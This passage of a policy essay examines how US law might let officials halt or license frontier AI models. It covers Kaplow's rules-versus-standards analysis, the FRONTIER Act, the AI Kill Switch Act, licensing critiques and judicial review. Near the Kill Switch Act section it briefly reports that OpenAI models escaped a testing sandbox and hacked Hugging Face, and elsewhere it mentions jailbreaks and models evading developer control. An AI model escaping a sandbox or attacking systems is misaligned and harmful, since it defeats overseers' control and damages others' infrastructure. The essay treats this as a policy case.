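If these assumptions are wrong, they accept that more rules might be better. The assumption about regulators' judgment is probably the weakest, since a regulator with little expertise may also struggle to tell good safeguards from bad ones. The proposal therefore needs close oversight and new staff as well as principles. A government that adopted only the principles would get few of the benefits while still facing most of the uncertainty.

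The proposal also gives the June letter only limited support. Under a principles-first law, Anthropic would have known before the launch that it had a legal duty to secure its model, and would have explained its safeguards to a regulator throughout. The letter, by contrast, imposed a license requirement that the department's earlier advice on cloud services gave developers no reason to expect.

### When a rule repays its cost

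In an economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when officials decide what the law requires, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards, when officials apply the law, for a standard. For the charter airline, "no pilot may fly more than eight hours a day" would be a rule, and "no pilot may fly when dangerously tired" would be a standard. The rule takes more work to write, because someone must first study fatigue. The standard takes more work to use, because inspectors and pilots have to decide each time how tired is too tired. A rule therefore becomes more worthwhile the more often people will apply the law. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires.

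In a hypothetical example, writing a rule for model licenses takes an agency 1,000 staff-days and cuts the time for each licensing decision from 60 staff-days to 20. The agency saves 40 days per decision, so it recovers the time spent writing the rule after 25 decisions. If the developer also saves 60 days of guessing what the agency wants, the total saving is 100 days per decision, and the time is recovered after 10. An agency that considers only its own staff time may therefore put off writing a rule that would already be worthwhile for the agency and developers together.

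The rule also has to last long enough to be used. On the same figures, it would have to stay current for these periods to break even:

| Decisions a year | Counting only the agency's savings | Counting developers' savings too |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 years 3 months | 2 years 6 months |
| 6 | 4 years 2 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 12 | 2 years 1 month | 10 months |
| 25 | 1 year | about 5 months |

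The best economic argument for discretion over frontier models is that a rule can become obsolete before it saves as much time as it took to make. With six decisions a year, a rule that is obsolete after one year saves 600 days but takes 1,000 to make. If the agency has to start from nothing each year, it loses 400 days every time.

The case for deciding each matter on its facts is weaker if the agency can update part of the rule. If a new test threshold takes 200 days and the rest of the text can stay, the agency and developers lose 400 days in the first year, gain 400 in the second, and are ahead from the third. Under the final version of SB 1047, for example, a state agency would have reset the computing threshold from 2027 while most of the definition stayed fixed.

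Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is, since a rule can have many exceptions and a standard can be crude. People who complain that rules don't fit the facts are often complaining about simple rules, and a more detailed rule might solve the problem, though it would take more work to draft. This answers part of Murphy's point about problems that vary too much for a general rule, but no one can draft an exception for a problem that nobody has yet imagined.

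The calculation leaves out the harm from wrong decisions. The harm from mistakenly approving one model, or from keeping a useful one off the market, could far outweigh all the staff-days in the table. If officials write a bad rule while they still know little, they would repeat the same mistake for every developer, which is another reason to begin with individual decisions.

### Whether secret decisions can create a standard

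The example assumes that, without a rule, developers learn nothing from each other's cases, but they could learn a good deal from published decisions. If these cut the time developers spend guessing from 60 days to 30, a rule would save 70 days per release and need 15 decisions to break even. Good precedents therefore make discretion less burdensome for developers and a rule less urgent.

One objection to deciding each matter on its facts is that it works only if the agency publishes its decisions with reasons. Even in *Chenery*, Murphy insisted that an agency state its grounds clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at them. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department "never explained" the export controls it lifted on 30 June. Other developers could learn from the case that a jailbreak might lead to a license requirement,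 but not how serious the jailbreak had to be. Settlements can be even less useful as precedents if nobody rules on the disputed point.

Publishing the reasons for a decision can endanger national security. A full account of a jailbreak would teach others to use it, and an account of what the government fears most could help a hostile state. But an agency can often explain a decision without describing the technique. Anthropic did this when it told the public what kind of flaws Fable 5 had found and how often its new classifier blocked the method. Larkspur could learn something if the government published a similar summary, saying how much the jailbreak added to what other public models can do and which safeguard was enough to end the restriction.

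Sometimes even a summary would reveal an intelligence source. Officials could instead privately brief security-cleared staff at each frontier developer. This would make discretionary decisions more predictable for companies that already have the government's attention, but a new company would not know the standard.

### What changes with more developers

Private briefings are practical only while there are few developers. The close oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommend has the same limit, because a small expert staff can follow five companies in detail but not fifty. They also assume that developers can handle uncertainty, which depends on the developer. A company with billions in revenue can send engineers to meet officials every day, as Anthropic did in June, but a start-up with one product might run out of money before officials reach a decision.

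The cost argument depends on the number of releases, which can be high even with few companies. If each of the six companies that signed the September accord released two covered models a year, the agency would make 12 decisions annually. At that rate, using the invented figures and including developers' savings, a rule would recover its cost in 10 months. Having few developers is therefore a good reason to delay a rule only if they also release models rarely.

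Neither Murphy's argument about unforeseen problems nor the officials' point about risks that appear after release depends on the number of developers. More developers would probably produce more surprises, but they would also give the agency experience faster, leaving it with less excuse for having no rule.

How quickly the number of covered companies grows depends partly on the legal definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that computing has become far cheaper and that training methods keep improving. The group may stay small if the law covers only the most capable models at any given moment. But if it covers every model above a fixed level of capability, many more companies will eventually qualify, and an agency that began case by case will have to write rules much sooner.

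## The case for a statute with published criteria

Many critics of the June letters agree that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model, but object to the way it did so. They want Congress to pass a law that states when officials may restrict a model, makes them give reasons and meet deadlines, and lets the developer go to court.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Anthropic's models "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. The center worries more about what officials can do while the rules are secret. They could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other's, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back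 a rival's. These cases are hypothetical, but outsiders cannot rule them out without seeing the rules. The center suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

A published standard would help officials too. If the Commerce Department stretches an old export rule to halt a model and a court strikes down the order, the model could return to the market before Congress can write a better law. An order under an explicit power is more likely to survive a court challenge. Developers that know which test results would lead to a halt can also strengthen their safeguards before a launch, so officials should have fewer launches to stop.

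### Davis's three remedies

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, made an earlier version of this argument in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He wrote largely about police officers, prosecutors and other officials whose everyday choices courts rarely review. Davis thought that no government could do without discretion, but that officials had far more of it than they needed, so he proposed to confine, structure and check it.

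Confining discretion means setting its outer limits, for example by allowing an agency to halt Larkspur's hacking model only if the model endangers lives. Structuring discretion means controlling how officials decide within those limits, mainly by making them publish their policies, findings, reasons and precedents. The agency might have to publish its hacking tests and explain how Larkspur's model did on them. Checking discretion means having someone else, such as a senior official or a judge, review the decision.

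Davis expected little from legislators, who often cannot write a precise standard for a problem they barely understand. He had more hope for agencies that make rules early, even if they begin by stating how they would decide a few hypothetical cases. This approach suits frontier models fairly well, because an agency that is not ready to define a "serious" jailbreak could still describe three hypothetical ones and say which would lead to a halt.

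### Legal safeguards for licensing models

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine which restrictions on AI models US courts would allow. They favor going further than a power to halt, by requiring a developer to show that its model is safe before training it, releasing its weights or selling access to it. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law first. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance.

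A developer would probably argue that a license requirement restrains its speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms and the text that people produce with it, but not its weights. The law is unsettled. In 1996 a federal district court sided with a cryptographer who argued that an export license requirement for his encryption software restrained his expression, but the litigation produced no binding precedent. Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system with enough procedural protections.

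The Supreme Court set out strong procedural protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected, could hold it back only briefly before a judge ruled, and had to get a prompt ruling. The Court has required less in later cases where a permit did not depend on the content of speech. A legislature could still adopt the stricter *Freedman* rules to be safe.

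Mark and Scher also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If the statute uses "shall," so that the agency must license any model that passes its published tests, Larkspur has a legal claim to a license once its model passes, and the agency would have to follow a fair procedure before revoking it. If the statute uses "may," Larkspur might have no claim.

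The main difficulty they see with such a system is that AI may advance faster than an agency can finish a rule. A statute could reduce this problem by letting officials act at once and justify their decisions soon afterwards.

### Anthropic's interest in the outcome

Anthropic called for a statutory process after the first June letter. It has since given members of Congress a draft bill, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

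The government had just forced Anthropic's models off the market, so the company had an obvious interest in making the next halt harder. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would spare Anthropic from following several sets of rules.

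A self-interested argument can still be right, and the Center for American Progress, which doesn't sell models, reaches a similar conclusion. But Anthropic's interest is a good reason to look closely at the threshold in its draft. If almost no model could meet the threshold, the power to halt could almost never be used.

### How the FRONTIER Act would halt a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed halt procedure before Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with Trahan and four other members from both parties, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

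Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone build a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

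Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Larkspur on 1 March. Before doing so, he must give Larkspur notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he states in writing why the danger is too imminent to allow this. Larkspur has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it waits until that day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses by 15 April unless he has replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. He can renew a final order as often as he likes, but each time he needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

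At the hearing, the Secretary must give Larkspur all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer.

The order also binds the Secretary. It must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary has to lift the order once Larkspur meets those criteria. Anthropic had no such list of criteria in June. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, so other developers could learn from them. Provisional orders go to congressional committees within three days, but he doesn't have to publish them.

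Larkspur cannot challenge the order in court until it becomes final, unless it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington can then set the order aside under arbitrary-and-capricious review if the Secretary did not reason through and explain his decision properly. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and under this bill a halt of that length could end before the Secretary had to rule on the hearing, and well before a judge saw the case. Anthropic would have received exit criteria sooner, but it probably would not have received a judgment.

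Davis would probably have found the FRONTIER Act weakest on structuring. If the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, he must apply them before making a final finding and include the resulting technical assessment, but the bill doesn't require him to publish any. Congress could fix this fairly easily, since the bill already gives the department 180 days to issue several other regulations.

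The bill would also be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid the bill by giving a different ground, as Lutnick did when he cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. The developer could argue that fear of a catastrophe was still a substantial part of the reason, which is enough under the bill, but a court would have to look beyond the reason given in the official's letter. The Center for American Progress proposes to close this gap by requiring disclosure and court access regardless of which authority the government uses.

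### Lawsuits, testing duties and shutdown orders

The FRONTIER Act's six sponsors had taken a different approach in June, when they released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call, described it as a discussion draft released days after the president's executive order on voluntary reviews. Its rules for frontier developers give no official the power to halt a model. A licensed outside verifier that concludes a developer's noncompliance poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general within seven days. The attorneys general can then sue for a penalty and an injunction "ensuring compliance".

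The draft requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a judge could stop a release that broke its developer's framework. It would be much harder to stop a dangerous model whose developer had complied with every requirement. The draft seems to address this problem by requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to report to Congress any gaps in its legal powers.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join an Energy Department testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, weights and other material on request. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would face a fine of at least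 $1 million a day.

Biometric Update's description of the bill mentions no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully might lawfully release a model that did badly in testing. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, argues that the bill gives the department no real regulatory oversight, but that the duty to provide information and the penalties make it a regulatory scheme in practice. Officials would exercise their discretion in the testing. If the department kept asking for more material, a developer might not know when it had done enough to launch.

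The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a "covered incident". Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it after OpenAI's models hacked the Hugging Face repository. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process", according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The bill provides more authority than process, because it sets no end date for an order and no burden of proof, though it does require the Secretary's response to be proportionate to the incident. A developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails, and the developer can petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

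A covered incident can be unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It can also be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Such a scenario counts even if it harms no one, and it could be common when millions of people use a model. The Secretary would then have wide discretion over which incidents to act on. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* pointed out that the Trump administration would make that choice for now.

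The definition also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's model broke out of a testing sandbox to attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the incident that prompted it. The government could reply that a test is no longer structured once the model has escaped.

| Proposal | Who decides | Threshold | Burden of proof | Time limit | Review |
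|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent, foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | Department hearing, then district court once the order is final |
| Great American AI Act draft | A judge, if an attorney general sues | Breach of the developer's legal duties | On the attorney general, as in most civil suits | Set by the judge | Ordinary appeal |
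| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release is unlawful without compliance; the Energy Department runs the tests | Failure to comply with the testing program | No danger to prove | Until the developer complies | No special route in Biometric Update's account |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has already occurred | None stated | None stated | Reconsideration within five days, then appeals court |
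| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Presumably on Commerce, which must ask for the halt | None in Baker Botts' account | Presumably an ordinary appeal |

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was still in committee in June, nine months after its introduction, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Baker Botts calls Anthropic's text an early, private draft. Members would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

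### How much discretion "foreseeable" leaves

Anthropic's threshold would remove some discretion. According to Baker Botts, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government could not stop a model because it disliked the model's political answers or because the developer had refused a military contract. It would have to claim that a catastrophe was near and bring evidence to a judge. An official with a grudge could still try to stop a model this way, but it would be harder than sending the developer a letter.

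The numerical criteria set a minimum size for the feared harm but no minimum probability. Suppose the Commerce Department thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that criminals will use Larkspur's model for a $2 billion attack on banks within three months, while Larkspur puts the chance at 1 in 2,000. The expected damage is $100 million on the department's estimate and $1 million on Larkspur's. Both agree that the attack would exceed the $1 billion threshold, so they disagree only about whether it is "foreseeable".

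Lawyers often call an event foreseeable if a reasonable person could anticipate it, even if it is unlikely. On that reading, Larkspur's own estimate might be enough to justify a halt. A stricter judge could require a substantial chance and reject the department's case. In Kaplow's terms, the $1 billion figure is a rule and "foreseeable" is a standard. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused damage on this scale or widespread deaths. That is some evidence about the odds, but it is weak evidence about a new model with abilities that earlier ones lacked.

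The effect of "foreseeable" therefore depends largely on who interprets it. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge that the risk was foreseeable. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would decide first, and a judge would ask only whether his decision was reasonable and lawful, which would give the Secretary considerably more discretion. Judges may be no easier to predict at first, since they would have no earlier cases to follow and little technical knowledge, but they usually publish their reasons.

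The Fable 5 dispute shows how much other wording can matter. Anthropic argued in June that rival models could find the same software flaws. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information that the public can already get from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model, so a comparison with GPT-5.5 would not have qualified. Anthropic could still have argued that the help its model gave was "publicly available", a phrase the bill uses separately in its clause on weapons.

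A precise threshold can also miss serious harm. If a model helped criminals carry out 1,000 separate attacks that each caused $5 million in damage, the total would be $5 billion, yet no single incident would come near the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Other agencies could still act against the model under any existing powers that applied, but Anthropic's draft would bar them from suspending it.

Congress could write a published test into the law. This would be more practical than a probability, such as a 1 in 100 chance within 90 days, which nobody can reliably measure. The law could presume that a risk is foreseeable if a model, with its safeguards on, completes a stated share of a set of attack tasks. Officials could still halt a model that passed, but they would have to explain what the test had missed. They would also need to keep the exact tasks secret and replace them often so that developers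 could not train their models for the test.

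## The case against licensing AI developers

Published criteria make a licensing law predictable only if they reflect the actual danger, and many opponents of licensing doubt that anyone can write such criteria. These opponents also expect officials to find ways around whatever criteria Congress writes, so they think developers could not predict officials' decisions even under a well-drafted statute.

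Critics of licensing usually argue against an "FDA for AI", named after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration might require developers to prove advanced models safe before releasing them, as drug companies must do with new drugs. The White House soon backed away from the comparison.

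Some opponents, including the newsletter Out of Control and the think tank Center for Data Innovation, reject any requirement to get permission before a release. Others would accept binding rules for the company but not a separate permission for each model. The best known is Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser.

### Whether anyone can test for the risk

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine "approval regulation", under which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government decides whether to license the product based at least partly on the results. They find that this approach fits frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define and the harms may involve Knightian uncertainty, meaning nobody can reliably estimate their probabilities. The risks may also spread from one place to another, and many actors take part in building and using a model.

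Defining the licensed product is hard when the developer keeps changing it. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, updates its hacking model every week. If each update needs a license, Larkspur must apply 52 times a year. If only a "substantial" update needs one, an official has to decide what is substantial, and Larkspur again has to guess what the official will decide.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that computing thresholds do not remove the guesswork. Officials would have to decide whether to count the computing power used for failed training runs or for generating artificial training data. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 1047. A law that referred directly to dangerous abilities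 would give developers a reason not to look for them.

Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful than many who share their doubts. They criticize approval regulation "simplistically applied" and think better tests and lessons from other AI rules could overcome some of the problems.

Hacking is probably the area where testing is most practical. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026) concedes that tests for some other harms are contested and underdeveloped, but points out that a model either exploits a real software flaw or doesn't. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) credits Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, with the argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, a government that waits for good tests before legislating could wait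 a very long time.

Both replies have some merit, but they support a narrower law than many advocates of licensing want. Officials would learn little about biological weapons from a hacking test. The test also would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, which was mostly about how much one jailbreak mattered when other models could find the same flaws.

### Who writes the criteria

Large companies can afford lawyers and survive a delayed launch, while start-ups and university labs often cannot, according to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Large companies may also help write the licensing test, which matters even more for predictability.

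Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the June executive order directed agencies to design the review framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. Leading companies confident of their access may gain more from shaping officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law. The essay predicts that making the process mandatory would entrench their position further. The law firm A&O Shearman was already urging companies to approach agencies early and position themselves as "trusted partners", although the order gave no criteria for choosing them. Decisions are therefore easier to predict for well-connected developers than for their rivals.

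Some opponents suspect that Anthropic wanted this outcome. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* suggests that the June restrictions may eventually give the company the licensing regime it had asked for.

But companies can influence officials without a licensing law. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning, reportedly to pass on concerns from parts of the industry. The version Trump signed in June cut the review period from 90 days to 30. If an agency had made a rule through public consultation, companies would at least have had to make some of their arguments where competitors could answer them.

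### Delay without a refusal

An official who wants something from a developer may be able to pressure it without refusing a license, by asking for another test or not replying. The developer then has no decision to challenge, and it loses money every week while it waits.

The June order requires no license, but it could still allow this because it sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model before the public does. Officials and a developer could keep a model at that stage indefinitely, as the chokepoint essay observes. Loesel (2026) fears in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that officials would use such control to extract concessions. They might first ask for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

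Delay is expensive because a frontier model earns much of its money in the few months before competitors catch up, as Ball argues in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Suppose a developer called Larkspur expects to earn $20 million a week until a rival launches in 20 weeks. An official hints that the review will take four more weeks unless Larkspur drops a feature worth $50 million. The delay would cost $80 million, so Larkspur drops the feature, even if the official had no legal power to demand it.

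Officials may also delay in good faith, because everyone can see the mistake if they approve a harmful product, but few people notice the benefits lost while a good one waits. The newsletter Out of Control gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. It also compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models stay current. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the figure for drugs includes research as well as the FDA's review.

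A deadline could remove most of the official's leverage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, must evaluate a model but cannot block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. With one week left before the deadline, the official could threaten Larkspur with only a $20 million loss, so Larkspur would keep its $50 million feature.

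The public bears the risk if the evaluator is too slow. The institute accepts that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's argument for mandatory vetting, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. Spread over 12 models, that would be $1.25 million each, with nothing left for CAISI's other work. A deadline in one law also doesn't stop officials from using another power, such as export control.

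Loesel doubts that legal limits last. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to public AI services in 2023. By his account, regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics, which turned the register into a licensing system. His example is a fair warning that officials' practice can go beyond a law's original purpose, but it is weaker evidence about a country where a developer has a realistic chance of defeating the regulator in court.

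### Whether an informal regime is worse

Ball thinks officials can be less predictable without a law than under a licensing law. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, written days after the first June letter, he contrasts the restrictions on Anthropic with the FDA's treatment of drug companies. Congress has listed the grounds on which the FDA may refuse a drug. The agency must explain a refusal in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball wants Congress to pass a law that constrains both AI companies and the government, though he says he is not asking for an FDA for AI.

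Later that month he argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. He concluded that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard. He was too pessimistic, since both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general release by mid-July, although no standard had been published. But the next developer could not tell from those releases what it would have to do.

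The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, is more hostile to regulation but reaches much the same view. It calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed but considers the informal process worse because outsiders cannot trace or dispute its decisions.

Refusing to pass a statute did not prevent the restrictions of June 2026, which weakens the view that passing no law is the safest course. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned on 26 May that blocking even a modest formal process would leave the government to negotiate case by case, and then to overreact in a crisis. The Commerce Department sent its letter 17 days later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* says the administration had reached for "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

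Some opponents of licensing changed their emphasis. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* asked Congress for a statutory framework with clear standards and transparent procedures, and Cato made a similar request. These requests are consistent with opposing licensing, because a law can limit what officials do to developers without requiring permission for every release.

Opponents can fairly reply that a licensing statute would not repeal the Commerce Department's export powers, so developers could face two sources of discretion instead of one unless Congress also removed the older powers. The events of June are therefore a strong argument for a law that restrains officials, but a much weaker one for a law that requires licenses.

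### What voluntary testing leaves to officials

Loesel would rely on voluntary testing by CAISI before release, which needs no new legislation. Ball and Frazier (2026) had made a similar proposal two days earlier in *Kicking the Tires*, reasoning that the administration had no authority to make vetting mandatory.

A voluntary program cannot bind a reckless developer, or one that cooperates at first and later changes its mind. It can also be less voluntary than it looks if officials can respond to a refusal with an export control letter, and developers have no written rules on which requests they can safely decline.

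*Out of Control* would add "rapid response to concrete threats". That is sensible, but someone in government must still decide when a threat is concrete and how far the response may go. The Commerce Department, for example, could have described its June letter as a rapid response to a concrete threat.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier regulation to any company whose spending on advanced AI research exceeds a threshold. Their sample text sets the threshold at $1 billion, either spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They use banks as their model because they think a developer's security and monitoring similarly affect the safety of every model it runs.

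Under such a law, Larkspur might report new capabilities and safety tests at regular intervals, and disclose major decisions between reports. It could update its model every week without anyone having to decide whether the result was a new model. The law could also cover the theft of a training secret or sabotage by an employee, which rules about models can miss.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already has tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They admit that they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous abilities spreading to smaller developers.

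The approach makes it much easier to foresee who must comply, but not what officials may demand, because Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open. The duties could be limited to disclosure or could resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licenses and continuous inspections. If officials could suspend a company's operating license, they could halt all its models at once, which would give them more leverage than control over a single release would.

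### Independent auditors

Ball proposes that the government certify private auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. He argues that private bodies can pay technical experts more, buy computing power faster and win trust abroad more easily than a federal agency can. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, one of the companies that would be audited, and that he was affiliated with Fathom, an organization that has its own name for such auditors.

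Certification could be compulsory, which would make it much like a license for the company. It could also bring benefits, such as government contracts or protection from lawsuits. Ball accepts the objection that auditors would at first hold each developer only to rules it wrote itself, but he expects better common standards to emerge as the auditors gain experience.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) are more concerned about who makes value judgments. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed requirements, but that letting industry set standards takes choices about values away from democratically accountable people. In Ball's summary of Hadfield's work, public authorities would decide how much risk to tolerate, and competing private regulators would work out how to meet that goal.

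Under private governance, government officials would still choose the auditors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers that opt in receive protection from liability when users misuse their models. Passages quoted in *Liability for Misuse of Models* give the government an absolute right to certify and decertify the private auditing bodies. If the government revoked a body's license for negligence or misconduct, every company under that body would lose its protection.

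Suppose one auditor covers Larkspur and two rivals. An official who wanted to pressure Larkspur could investigate the auditor, and all three companies would have reason to worry. Ball would deny the official broad power to make rules, which would limit what the official could demand openly. Published grounds for decertification would also help, but they would have to describe good auditing in a field where nobody has much experience with it.

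Private auditors may also be unnecessary while there are so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private auditing industry, which would have to be built from scratch.

### Liability after harm

Under liability, a developer can release its model without permission but must pay if the model causes harm that the law attributes to the developer's conduct. Because there is no review, officials cannot use a slow one to extract concessions. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for the framework it discusses. That position conflicts with Ball's plan, which rewards certification with protection from some lawsuits. Broader protection would further reduce a certified company's exposure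 to liability.

Courts would have discretion too. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms. Larkspur could not know before a launch whether a judge or jury would later consider its safeguards reasonable. It could estimate this better after several cases, but each would require a serious accident first.

Liability is also limited by what a developer can pay. If Larkspur has $3 billion in assets and no insurance, and its model causes $20 billion in damage, the victims can recover at most 15 percent of their losses. Larkspur would lose no more in a $20 billion disaster than in a $3 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to discourage the largest disasters.

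## When courts set aside an inconsistent agency decision

Supporters and opponents of licensing both count on the courts to restrain officials. Under the APA, a judge must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Judges have drawn several more specific tests from that phrase and from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and most concern how the agency reached and explained its decision. A judge who applies them does not decide whether a model is dangerous, and a developer can win its case and still not get a license.

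Suppose Congress has created an agency that may license a model if it finds the release "consistent with public safety". The agency's guidance asks applicants for their model's score on a named set of hacking tasks, and lets them choose how to show that their safeguards work. Two developers, Larkspur and Fenwick, each apply with a model that solves 60 percent of the tasks. The models have the same safeguards, which each company has tested with its own staff but which no outside experts have tried to break. The agency licenses Fenwick's model but refuses to license Larkspur's because its safeguards haven't been tested by outside experts.

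Larkspur can sue under the APA because the Act covers this invented agency. Congress has exempted export controls, including the June letters to Anthropic, from most of the Act.

### Whether the reason fits the evidence

The leading case on reasoned explanation is about a federal standard that would have required all cars built after September 1983 to have airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. In 1981, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rescinded the standard. Carmakers planned to use automatic belts in almost all their cars, mostly a detachable kind, and the agency doubted that people would leave them attached.

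In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal agency's rescission of its requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags in cars was arbitrary and capricious. If detachable automatic belts were ineffective, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not considered doing so. Pierce (2026) notes that the agency had also relied on a factual finding inconsistent with the evidence in its own record.

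According to The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026), an agency has to examine the relevant data, connect the facts rationally to its decision and explain the decision satisfactorily. It fails to meet this standard if it relies on improper factors or ignores an important aspect of the problem.

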